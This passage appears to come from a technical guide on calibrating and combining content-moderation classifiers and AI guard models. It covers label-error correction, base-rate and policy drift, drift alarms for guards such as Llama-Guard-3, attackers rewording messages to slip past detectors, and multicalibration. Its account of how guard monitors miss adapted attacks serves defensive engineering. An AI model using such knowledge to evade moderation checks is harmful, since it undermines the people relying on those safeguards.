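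CLARA could also treat a classifier's scores as coming from an extra reviewer. That makes sense for deciding about an item, but the resulting labels shouldn't be used to calibrate the same classifier, because its scores helped determine them. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that people made more mistakes on difficult items. Classifier scores could reflect that difficulty, and they were working on reviewer error rates that vary with the score.

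Asking one language model the same question ten times is a poor substitute for asking ten reviewers. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven models on whether an answer matched a reference solution. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts. They estimate that even unlimited repetition on that half would be equivalent to fewer than two.

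The standard latent class model assumes that votes are independent, so it fails badly when all ten votes on an item come from the same reviewer model. A reviewer model that repeats itself gives most items either zero or ten positive votes, whether it is right or wrong, and the latent class method counts this consistency as accuracy. The method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% interval for the false positive rate never contained the true value.

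Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation between votes on the same item. On the balanced data, the new intervals contained the actual false positive rate about 90% of the time, but they were about twelve times as wide. The method needs at least five votes per item, and it works well only if r is far above f. When the difference between r and f was below 0.2, its estimates of the share of positive items were off by 34 percentage points on average.

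A few human labels fix part of this. In the settings where r exceeded f, revealing the true label of 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated share from 12.2 to 2.7 points. The gain would be smaller in practice, because Zhang and Martinez chose labelled items in proportion to the true classes, which a real service can't do. The labels didn't improve the ranking of the other items, whose average AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.75. Human labels therefore help estimate how often the model is wrong overall, but not which other messages it is wrong about.

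### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A service that can have people label a random sample doesn't need to model the reviewers' errors. For estimating an overall rate, Zhang and Martinez recommend two methods, *prediction-powered inference* and *design-based supervised learning*. Both estimate the rate from the model's verdicts on a large sample, then subtract the model's average error on the small human-labeled sample.

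Suppose a model labels 50,000 random messages and marks 1,450 of them, or 2.9%. People then label a random 2,000 of the 50,000. The model marked 58 of those 2,000, while people mark 40, including 4 that the model missed. The model's rate in this sample is too high by 18/2,000, or 0.9 points, so the corrected estimate for all the messages is 2.0%. If the human verdicts are right, this estimate is correct on average, even if the model's errors cluster near the policy line or coincide with the detector's.

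Precision improves only modestly, with a standard error of about 0.26 points compared with 0.31 for the 2,000 human labels alone. Choosing the human sample more carefully helps more. If people review 500 of the 1,450 messages that the model marked and 1,500 of those it passed, and the analyst weights each group by its size, the standard error falls to about 0.14 points with the same 2,000 reviews. Most of the remaining error comes from violations that the model missed, because each one found in the sample represents more than 30 messages.

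The same correction can produce a calibration map, because it is the doubly robust method with the model's verdict as the prediction.

The people who review the small sample must not see the model's verdict. If they saw it and accepted half of the model's mistakes, they would find an error of 0.45 points instead of 0.9, and the "corrected" rate would be 2.45%.

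## Does a calibrated probability stay right when traffic, policy or the classifier changes?

A calibration map reflects the weeks its labels came from. Even if the sample was random and the verdicts were right, the map can become inaccurate later, and how to fix it depends on what changed.

| What changed | What must have stayed the same | Repair | New verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| base rate | how violations score, and how harmless items score | shift the log-odds | none, or a small audit |
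| mix of items | the violation rate within each kind of item | reweight the old labels | none, unless a kind is new |
| policy | the items and their scores | relabel or drop old verdicts | yes |
| classifier version | the items and their verdicts | rescore the old items and refit the map | none, if the service kept the items |

### When only the base rate moves

The repair is the log-odds shift that Platt scaling's intercept can make and temperature scaling can't. If a guard model calibrated on balanced data gives a message 0.9, and 1% of live traffic is violating, the log-odds fall to 2.20 − 4.60 = −2.40, a probability of 0.083. In general:

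new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

Here π is the base rate in the labelled data and q is the base rate now. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives the same correction for any number of classes.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.7 were calibrated on such data, it would mean a 20% chance of toxicity where about 10% of content is toxic, which matches what Vidgen and colleagues measured on political tweets. But probably less than 10% of their tweets were toxic, so adjusting for the base rate alone would have given a probability below 20%.

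The shift is right only if violations and harmless items are each distributed across the scores as they were before. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the example of an outbreak, which makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. If a news event makes users send twice as many of the usual threats, the condition roughly holds. But if a spam ring sends 10,000 copies of one message that scores 0.6, violations become concentrated at 0.6 and no single shift is right for every score.

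The service also needs to estimate q, the share of current messages that are violations. If it reviews 2,000 random messages and finds 20 violations, its estimate is 1%, with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. Lowering or raising q by one standard error changes the adjusted probability from 0.083 to 0.066 or 0.100.

There are two common ways to estimate q, the share of current messages that are violations, without new labels. One is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with a detector in place of a reviewer. Suppose a detector has only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and was calibrated on a balanced set. It gives the high score to 90% of violations and 10% of harmless messages. If 18% of current messages get the high score, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.18, so q is 10%.

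The other method, *expectation–maximisation* (EM), uses the old base rate as its first estimate of the new one. It corrects every message's probability for the current estimate, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. In this example, the estimate goes from 50% to 24%, 16%, 13% and 12%, and settles at 10%. At that base rate, a message with a high score has a 50% probability of being a violation.

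With real scores the two methods can disagree. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on balanced artificial data and applied it to sets with other base rates. When the true rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the first method 18.1%. Using the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate. But an error of nearly five points would make the estimate useless to a service where 1% of messages are violations. Saerens and colleagues also propose a statistical test for whether the base rate has changed. It was significant in all ten runs at each changed rate and in none at the unchanged rate, but the smallest change they tried was ten percentage points.

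EM also needs good starting probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) stresses that the classifier must be both calibrated and reasonably accurate. Alexandari and colleagues got the best results after calibrating with an intercept, which for a yes-or-no question means Platt scaling. Temperature scaling can leave the average probability too high or too low, and EM then counts that error as a change in traffic. Alexandari and colleagues therefore set π to the average calibrated probability on the old data instead of the share of positive labels. They prove that only this choice makes EM return the original base rate when nothing has changed.

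A recent test suggests that EM alone corrects little of the error. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) resampled a hate speech dataset to change its class frequencies and scored it with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for whatever options the customer defines. Jev's average confidence-ECE under shift was 0.271. EM lowered this to 0.254, while recalibration on labelled data followed by EM lowered it to 0.071. Most of the error predated the shift. EM did worse than no correction when it started from the true class shares, as the argument about π would predict. Label-free estimates are therefore more useful for prompting a check of the audit sample than for replacing it.

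### When the mix of items moves

The chat service may also start to receive different kinds of messages, for instance after a launch in Germany. If a given score means the same risk in every language, the map stays right. But suppose that among messages A scores at 0.70, 30% of the English ones and 10% of the German ones are violations. When German made up 20% of messages at that score, the map gave 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. If the German share rises to 60%, the correct probability falls to 18%.

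The service can correct this without new reviews by multiplying each old label's weight by the new share of its language divided by the old share. English labels at that score get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and German ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. A separate map for each language would also work but needs more labels. Reweighting can't help if the old log contains no German.

The scores alone don't show which repair is right. With the two-score detector at a base rate of 10%, the share of high scores might rise from 18% to 26%. If only the base rate has changed, 20% of messages are now violations, and a high-scoring message has a 69% chance of being one. If the service is instead getting more of the kind of message that scores high, that chance is still 50%, and 14% of messages are violations. Reviewing 100 random high-scoring messages would usually distinguish the two cases, because the standard error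 is about five points and the two probabilities are 19 points apart.

Overall averages can stay steady while the mix of content changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares earlier and later news comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Its overall measure of drift stayed below the alarm threshold, and the predicted share of toxic comments hardly moved, but the rate of identity attacks rose by about three percentage points and the model became more likely to miss toxic comments. A service should therefore monitor each group it cares about separately.

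*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* takes a middle course between the two repairs. It splits each class into subclasses, assumes that only their shares change, and estimates the new shares from unlabelled data. If the violations consist of spam, threats and insults, a wave of ordinary spam fits this assumption but not the simpler one, while a new kind of spam fits neither.

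### When the policy moves

A policy change alters what counts as a violation, while the messages and their scores stay the same. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu about hostility between men and women. A policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 of them. Shifting the log-odds can't correct the calibration map after such a change, because the relabeled posts don't score like the other violations.

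CaseLaw classifies a post by a vote among the most similar past cases, so the platform can adapt it by relabelling stored cases, without retraining a model. Applying new labels therefore takes less work, but somebody still has to relabel the cases. Each stored case also has a similarity threshold, which Lu and colleagues set using posts labelled under the policy in force.

After a policy change, reviewers often need to recheck only some of the old verdicts. Suppose the chat service has 2,000 violations and 98,000 harmless messages labeled under policy v3. If v4 only relaxes a rule, such as the ban on mild insults, everything harmless under v3 is still harmless, and reviewers need to reread at most the 2,000 violations. If v4 only adds a ban, the old violations are still violations, but some of the harmless messages may not be harmless anymore. Reviewers can then reread a random 2,000 of the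 98,000, each with its old weight multiplied by 49. If nobody can relabel, the service should leave out the old verdicts and accept a simpler calibration map until new ones arrive.

Rules also change without a new version number. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company whose experts revise the labelling guidelines whenever weekly human review finds a recurring failure. A moderation log should therefore record the date of the guidelines along with the policy version.

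### When the classifier changes

A new version of a detector can give the same message a different score, so the old calibration map no longer applies. The old verdicts are still valid. If the service kept the messages, it can score them with the new version and refit the map without new reviews. The refit should use the old version's review propensities, because those determined which messages got a verdict. The service also needs to know whether the vendor trained the new version on those same messages.

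This assumes that the service's operators know about the update. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that Perspective had apparently changed without any announcement. They rescored about 100,000 text prompts first scored before September 2020, and the number above the usual cut-off of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Among the full texts, the number scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to about 5,000. A platform that sent such texts to review at 0.75 would have lost about four-fifths of its queue without any change in what people wrote.

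They then rescored the outputs of the 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. On the main toxicity measure, 13 models' results changed, which produced 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

The texts have to be rescored with the new version, because a table converting old scores to new ones would not have solved the problem. Around 10,000 prompts moved from above the cut-off to below it and 232 moved the other way, and no table that preserves the order of the scores can produce both changes.

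Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw gave users of its Perspective API no changelog and no way to stay on a fixed version. Jigsaw announced updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them there. The API is now closing; it stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Once it closes, nobody will be able to rescore a text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it behaved. The texts include a platform's own messages only if those messages are in a public dataset.

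A service can catch unannounced updates by sending the same thousand texts to each detector every day and comparing the scores. However, some detectors' scores vary even without an update. Iqbal and colleagues sent Jev the same 500 items per dataset four times. It returned identical probabilities for only 19% to 87% of them, depending on the dataset, with differences of up to 0.29. For a detector like that, the service should base any alarm on average scores over many texts.

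OpenAI warns that its scores may need recalibration after upgrades. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that model judges may also need it when the subject matter, grading rubric or response format changes. It also mentions an annotation tool that gave every label imported from older files a confidence of 1.0. A calibration map fitted to that field would have treated those labels as certain because of a file-format problem.

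### Regime-Conditional Verification

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) combines calibration, monitoring and repair in one system, which needs access to the guard model's internals. Because "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are wrong in different ways, the system has a separate probe for each, with its own Platt map. One estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict missed a violation, and the other estimates the probability that an "unsafe" verdict blocked something harmless. The system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. The probability of a violation is the first probe's estimate after a "safe" verdict, and 1 minus the second probe's estimate after an "unsafe" one.

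Across three guards and two datasets, these estimates had an ECE of 0.011 to 0.014. Reversing verdicts raised agreement with the policy in all six combinations and recovered 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the guards had passed. Once each verdict had its own probe, adding a separate Platt map for each verdict changed average agreement by less than 0.03 percentage points.

A verdict usually counted as wrong if GPT-5-Nano, applying a written policy, disagreed with it. GPT-5-Nano matched the datasets' human labels on 92% to 93% of items. The corrections helped in four combinations and hurt in two when they were scored against those human labels instead. WildGuard's agreement with the human labels on its own dataset fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. The probes had learned how GPT-5-Nano applies the policy, including where it differs from the annotators. The low ECE is therefore evidence that the system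 predicts GPT-5-Nano's verdicts well.

Averaging the probes' calibrated error probabilities estimates the guard's error rate without labels, but only while the probes stay calibrated. A change in traffic may break that calibration, so the monitoring alarm relies less on the exact estimates. It counts verdicts whose estimated chance of being right is below 50% and those below 95%, and it fires when either count stays above its normal rate.

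Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on Llama-Guard-3 with ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen in training. After 2,000 ordinary items, the share of items from one new category rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The alarm fired in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of items and roughly 420 attack items had arrived. It also fired on 14 of 90 streams with no attack. A standard test that compares the distribution of scores also detected the attack in all 100 runs, at a median share of 13.4% and with no false alarms, so a service without access to its guard's internals loses little in detection. It loses more in correction, where using only Llama-Guard-3's score reduced the share of missed unsafe items recovered on one dataset from 70% to 22%.

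After an alarm, the system gets 300 new labels, refits the probes and checks them on another 300. It accepts the update if recall and the share of harmless items blocked are each no more than five points worse than before the attack. If not, it can get more labels, up to 1,200 for refitting plus the 300 for checking. This worked in 79 of 100 episodes, and the median number of labels used across all episodes was 600. With every available label in the dataset, 87 succeeded.

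Calling all 79 episodes "repaired" is generous, because recall improved in only 44 of them and the median change was 1.4 points. The 300-label check has a standard error of three to seven points on recall, against a tolerance of five, so chance decided the outcome of some episodes. In five longer tests, where one attack followed another, the system treated each accepted attack as part of normal traffic. Two of these tests ended with a new attack that never set off the alarm. Sandoval and Topcu also simulated all the drift by mixing in categories from the dataset on a fixed schedule.

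### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can change their wording until a message gets through, which breaks the base-rate correction's assumption that violations keep scoring as they did before. In the earlier example of the two-score detector, 18% of messages score high at a base rate of 10%. Suppose violations double to 20% of traffic, but attackers have learned to avoid certain words, so only 20% of violations score high instead of 90%. The share of high scores falls to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%, so the correction would lower its estimate of the base rate even though violations have doubled.

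EM would put the base rate at 2.5%. The service would conclude that violations had fallen by three-quarters when they had doubled, and it would lower every probability. The corrected map would assign low-scoring messages a 0.3% probability of being violations, but 18% of them would be violations.

An audit of 200 random low-scoring messages would find about 36 violations where the map predicts fewer than one. For the same reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people keep reviewing ordinary cases as well as flagged and borderline ones. Once an audit shows that attackers have adapted, the service needs to refit the whole map on recent labels. Giving old violations extra weight doesn't help, because they show how attackers used to write.

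### Late labels

Recent labels are also the least complete. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) studied 10.6 million labels that the social network Bluesky's own moderation service put on posts in 2025. The median delay before labelling was 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". If Bluesky fitted a calibration map to the last seven days and treated unlabelled posts as harmless, it would miss more than half of the posts that would eventually be labelled "rude", and rudeness would appear to have declined every week.

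Leaving out messages without a verdict causes a different problem, because the recent data then consists mostly of messages that reviewers or automatic tools decide fastest. The service can treat the chance that a verdict has arrived as another review propensity, and weight each verdict by the inverse of that chance. If half of the verdicts on some kind of message arrive within eight days, each verdict on an eight-day-old message of that kind gets a weight of 2. This assumes that violations and harmless messages wait equally long, which fails if reviewers settle obvious violations first. It is safer to fit the map only to messages old enough for nearly all their verdicts to have arrived, and to use the newest ones as a warning of change.

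Some messages never receive a verdict. When Singh and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had, which puts the service's recall at 0.222. Waiting another month would not have closed that gap. A service can avoid the delay for the messages that matter most to calibration by reviewing its random audit sample first.

### How far back to go

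A calibration map fitted to a longer window of past reviews has less sampling error because it uses more labels, but it lags further behind the current base rate because those labels are older. Suppose random reviews find about ten violations a week, and the base rate grows by 2% of its value each week. The table gives both errors for this case as a percentage of the current base rate.

| Window | Violations | Sampling error | Too low because of lag |
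|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 40 | 16% | 4% |
| 8 weeks | 80 | 11% | 8% |
| 12 weeks | 120 | 9% | 11% |
| 26 weeks | 260 | 6% | 22% |

About eight weeks is best here. With ten times as many reviews, a shorter window would win.

Instead of using a cut-off, a service can gradually reduce the weight of labels as they age, as Meta does. By Kish's formula, weights that halve every 30 days give the same effective sample size as a flat window of 87 days, and the average age of the labels is also the same, 43 days. A month after a sudden change, half of the fading weight is on new data, compared with about a third of the flat window. After 87 days, the flat window contains no old data, while the fading weights still put 13% on it. If the service knows the date of the change, as it does for a new policy, it should instead drop the labels from before that date.

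Different parameters of the calibration map can also be fitted to labels from different time windows. If mainly the base rate changes, Platt scaling's slope stays the same and only the intercept changes. The service can fit the slope to six months of labels, using a separate intercept for each month so that base-rate changes don't distort the slope, and then set the current intercept from the last few weeks of labels. This stops working when attackers adapt, because that changes the slope too.

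*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a company where people relabel a sample each week. The company uses the sample to detect drift, then thins it to keep the classes balanced and adds it to the pool of data for tuning its model judges. Balancing may suit tuning, but a calibration map fitted to that pool would have the pool's base rate, and its log-odds would need shifting back to live traffic's base rate before use.

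## Once each score is calibrated, can the probabilities be compared and combined?

Suppose the chat service now has a new calibration map for each detector, and all the maps are fitted to the same event, population and unit. A probability of 0.30 then means the same thing whichever detector it came from, so the service can sort messages scored by A or B into one queue. But most messages have scores from both detectors, and the two probabilities for a message can differ widely.

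### Two probabilities for one message

Suppose A's map gives item 3 in the log a probability of 4% and B's map gives it 46%. Both can be right, because item 3 belongs to two groups: 4% of all messages with its A score are violations, and 46% of all messages with its B score are. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates it with life insurance. Alice's chance of dying within a year depends on whether the insurer compares her with people of her age, her weight or her job. The insurer can't use everything it knows about her, because too few people would be left to compare her with.

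Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call a forecast ideal if it is the correct probability given the information it is based on. Two ideal forecasts can differ because they are based on different information. It would be best to pool that information, for instance by training one detector on everything that A and B use. A service that receives only the scores can try to estimate P(Y = 1 | score A, score B), the share of violations among messages with that pair of scores.

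The two separate probabilities don't determine the combined probability. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) give an example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* with a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one of the coins at random. Two forecasters each see it land heads once and correctly report a 2/3 chance that it is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3, but if they saw separate flips, it is 4/5.

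### Errors that cancel across groups

A map can be calibrated on all traffic but wrong for every group within it. Suppose a map gives 1,000 messages a probability of 6%. Half are in German, where 10% are violations, and half are in English, where 2% are, so 6% is correct on average. A service that blocks at 5% would block all 1,000. Among the English messages, it would block 49 harmless ones for each violation, although a 5% threshold is meant to allow at most 19.

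The same thing can happen across harm types, if a detector recognises insults better than fraud. It can also happen across queues, because messages that users report are riskier than unreported ones with the same score.

Fitting a separate calibration map for each group works if there are only a few groups and they don't overlap. In a study of image generators, Xu and colleagues fitted one map for images made from written prompts and another for images made from learned embeddings. But a message has a language, a topic and a sender, and correcting calibration by language can make it worse by topic. Fitting a map for every combination soon leaves too few labels for each. Ten languages, five topics and ten probability bins make 500 cells, so 500 reviewed violations would average one per cell.

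### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* requires the probabilities to be right within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. For every group S in a chosen collection and every probability v,

P(Y = 1 | p = v, item in S) ≈ v.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to be calibrated within each of many groups. The definition allows a gap of up to α between the predicted probability and the actual rate. It also exempts up to a share α of each group, because some sets of group members with the same prediction are too small to check.

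Their algorithm looks for a cell, meaning the items in one group with about the same probability, where the predictions are off. If the average prediction in the cell is v̄ and the observed share of violations is r, every item in the cell gets

new p = old p + (r − v̄),

cut off at 0 and 1. In the example, the German messages move from 0.06 to 0.10 and the English ones to 0.02. They now share those probabilities with other messages, so the algorithm has to recheck the cells they joined. It must also check overlapping groups, such as new accounts. It stops when no large cell is off by more than the tolerance.

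Each correction lowers the average squared error in its cell by (r − v̄)², which is 0.0016 for the German messages. The total error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. The falling error also means that multicalibration doesn't reduce accuracy, at least if the cell rates are estimated well.

Meeting that condition takes a lot of labels. The algorithm picks each cell after looking at the data, so it can correct random noise. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, report that the best possible methods need a number of labels proportional to about 1/ε³ to reach an error of ε, and the standard ones at least 1/ε⁴. Halving the error therefore takes about 8 times as many labels with the best possible methods and at least 16 times as many with the standard ones, compared with 4 times for estimating a single rate.

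*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) explains that multicalibrated predictions support near-optimal decisions for a broad family of loss functions. A service could therefore change how it weighs different errors without refitting the calibration map. For logs that contain only confirmed violations and unlabelled items, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) adapts the procedure by correcting each cell's estimated error for the missing labels.

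### Multicalibration at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of models. It reports that engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection, so the method requires only features, such as language or account age. It uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees take the features and the current probability as inputs, so they can isolate a region, such as German items with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.08, and adjust its log-odds. A correction may create errors elsewhere, so the method starts another round from the new probabilities. It stops when the log-loss on held-out items begins to rise. If the first round increases that loss, the method keeps the original predictions.

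Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and mortgages. They measured each group's calibration error in units of its standard error and used the largest. MCGrad reduced this worst-group error by 56% on average, and isotonic regression reduced it by 10%. Isotonic regression had the best overall calibration, with about a third of the uncorrected model's error, but its worst-group error averaged 24.0 standard errors, compared with 29.1 without correction.

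Meta also ran live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, and 24 of them did significantly better with MCGrad. The tests measure more than calibration. For one model, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.18 to 0.24, while the Brier score barely changed, from 0.0117 to 0.0116. Rescaling alone can't raise that area, so MCGrad must have partly retrained the model by learning something new from the features.

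On another Meta platform, MCGrad lowered the ECE of 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. The baseline models were uncalibrated, which made them easier to improve on. In a later round with 65 models, the ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. When Tax and colleagues investigated bad cases from the earlier round, they mostly found mistakes in how engineers had defined the training and test sets. They have not tried the method on text or images, and they warn that it can do harm after some kinds of drift.

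Researchers disagree about whether a dedicated multicalibration method is worth the extra step. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary calibration, such as isotonic regression, sometimes gave better multicalibration than a dedicated method. Tax and colleagues found the opposite in production. The dedicated method uses labels that could otherwise go to training. That drawback doesn't apply to a service that buys its guard model, so such a service has more reason to try multicalibration, provided it has thousands of reviewed violations.

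MCGrad now also has some theoretical support. Meta's follow-up, *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026), gives a guarantee that holds on average over groups. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove one for the worst group, if the trees are flexible enough and the final probabilities are rounded to a fixed set of values. They also show that the calibration error can be arbitrarily large without rounding. A service with rare violations should round in finer steps near zero, since rounding to whole percentages would turn both 0.1% and 0.4% into 0.

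### Combining two detectors

Suppose that 10% of messages are violations, and that two detectors each give a calibrated probability of either 0.50 (high) or 0.056 (low). Of 10,000 messages, each detector scores 1,000 high, and 500 of those are violations. The other 9,000 score low and include the remaining 500 violations. So each detector gives a high score to 50% of violations and 5.6% of harmless messages.

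Suppose the detectors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among violations, A's score doesn't help predict B's, and the same is true among harmless messages. Both detectors then score 250 of the 1,000 violations high, but only 28 of the 9,000 harmless messages, so a message with two high scores has a probability of 250/278, or 0.90, of being a violation. If A's score is high and B's is low, the probability is 250/722, or 0.35. If both are low, it is 0.03. If B is instead a copy of A, its score adds no information, and the probability after two high scores is still 0.50.

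The table compares these correct answers with five common rules. The last column shows how many violations each rule predicts in 10,000 messages when the detectors are conditionally independent. The true number is 1,000.

| | Both high | One high | Both low | Predicted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, if independent | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.030 | 1,000 |
| Correct, if B copies A | 0.50 | never occurs | 0.056 | – |
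| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 1,321 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.056 | 1,000 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.108 | 1,865 |
| Sum of log-odds | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 248 |
| Sum of log-odds, minus the base rate's | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.030 | 1,000 |

**The maximum** is right when the detectors are copies of each other. If they are independent, it leaves out the evidence in the lower score, so a message with two high scores ranks no higher than a message with one, and a low score from B doesn't offset a high score from A.

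**The average** predicts the right total but is too cautious about individual messages. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if the forecasts are identical. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the average's underconfidence grows with the disagreement between the forecasts. A common repair, *extremizing*, pushes the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. Satopää and colleagues show that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much information the forecasters share. But their model assumes the event has a prior probability of one half, and when violations are rare, extremizing can move the average the wrong way. In the table, it would push 0.28 towards 0, when the correct answer is 0.35. Averaging works better on overconfident forecasts, as the review *Forecast combinations*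 (2022) notes, so a team that averages raw guard scores should calibrate the result afterwards.

**Noisy-OR**, 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), gives the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. It is the wrong formula here because both detectors estimate the probability of the same event. It would suit a message with a 30% chance of being hate speech and a 20% chance of being spam, where the chance of at least one violation is 44% if the two are independent.

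**Adding log-odds** counts the base rate twice, once in each probability. Subtracting it once gives

log-odds = log-odds(p_A) + log-odds(p_B) − log-odds(base rate),

which is exact for conditionally independent detectors. For copies, it turns a correct 0.50 into 0.90.

Most pairs of detectors fall between copies and independence, since they read the same words and often learn from similar data. Suppose B copies A's score on a random half of messages and is conditionally independent on the rest. Then a message that both score high has a 0.59 probability of being harmful, much closer to the answer for copies than to the 0.90 for independence. Both detectors would falsely flag only 28 harmless messages if they were conditionally independent, but this much copying raises the number to 264. Detectors can be far from independent, as with the nine language models whose votes were worth only 2.2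 independent ones.

Combining the scores can change which messages the service blocks. With a blocking threshold of 5%, the service would block every message if it used either detector alone, because even a low score means a probability of 5.6%. With two independent detectors, it can pass the 83% of messages that both detectors score low.

### Reviewing the disagreements

Roth and colleagues propose using data to settle disagreements between models. If two models disagree on many items, the analyst takes a large group where one model's probabilities are well above the other's and measures the actual rate in that group. At least one model must be wrong there, and the analyst corrects it with the same update step as in multicalibration. Each correction lowers the squared error, so the models soon agree on nearly all items. Roth and colleagues suggest sending the few remaining disagreements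 to experts. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) mentions an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on the best action.

In the independent example, reviewers would find that 35% of messages with a high A score and a low B score are violations. The models give this group probabilities of 0.50 and 0.056, so both move to 0.35. After the same correction for the opposite group, the models agree on every message. But when both scores are high, both models give 0.50, although 90% of these messages are violations. Because the models agree, nothing prompts a check. Roth and colleagues say that their method guarantees agreement but may stop while the probabilities are still far from the true rates. The service should therefore also review messages on which its detectors agree.

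### Fitting a joint model

The safest way to combine detectors is to estimate their overlap from reviewed messages. A simple *joint model* is a logistic regression with the log-odds of both calibrated probabilities, L_A and L_B, as inputs:

log-odds = c + a × L_A + b × L_B

For conditionally independent detectors in the example, the fit would give a = b = 1 and c = 2.20, where c is the base-rate correction. If B were a copy of A, a and b would add up to 1 and c would be 0. When B copies A half the time, no choice of a, b and c fits all the combinations, so the model also needs a term for the product of L_A and L_B. MCGrad's trees can also capture this interaction if B's score is one of the features. Calibrating each detector beforehand still helps, because the joint model's inputs are then on a common scale and it needs fewer parameters.

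The labels must cover all combinations of scores. Reviewers mostly see messages that A flagged, so the joint model depends on the weighted audit sample for messages that A passed. Some combinations will be rare. In the example, 278 of 10,000 messages get two high scores, so a 1% random sample would contain about three of them. Reviewing 20 random messages from that group would usually be enough to tell a probability of 0.50 from 0.90, since the standard error is at most 11 percentage points.

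Three detectors with ten score bins each produce 1,000 combinations, and most will have few labels or none. The regression can still estimate a probability for each combination because it assumes a simple relationship between the scores and the probability. An analyst who wants to correct the regression where particular combinations depart from it can start with its prediction for each combination and adjust that only as labels arrive. Suppose the prediction is 0.50 and the analyst gives it the weight of ten reviews, five of them violations. If reviewers then find 4 violations among 5 messages, the new estimate is (5 + 4) / (10 + 5) = 0.60, compared with a raw share of 0.80.

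Sometimes, by design, few messages get scores from both detectors. If B is expensive to run, the service may use it only on messages where A's score is inconclusive. B then has no scores for messages that A scored very high or very low, so reviewers' labels can't be used to work out what B's score means for those messages. Running both detectors on a small random sample of all traffic provides the missing scores.

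The joint model also has to handle missing scores, since B may time out or not support a language. Suppose B copies A, and the joint model gives each a weight of 0.5. If the software fills a missing B score with log-odds of 0, a low A score with log-odds of −2.83 produces joint log-odds of 0.5 × −2.83 = −1.42, or a probability of about 0.20 instead of 0.056. A separate model for each set of available scores is better, because a message with no B score then gets its probability from A alone. The service should fit the A-only model on messages where B was missing, if it has enough of them, because B may fail mostly on long messages or images, which can have a different violation rate.

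### Meta's review queue in 2022

Avadhanula and colleagues give the fullest public account of how a large platform combines its detectors. Meta first gave each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers' time. It then moved to a single ranking model, WPIE, which was better overall but less precise than the specialised detectors on some types of violation. The new system brought back all the detectors and learned how much to rely on each one.

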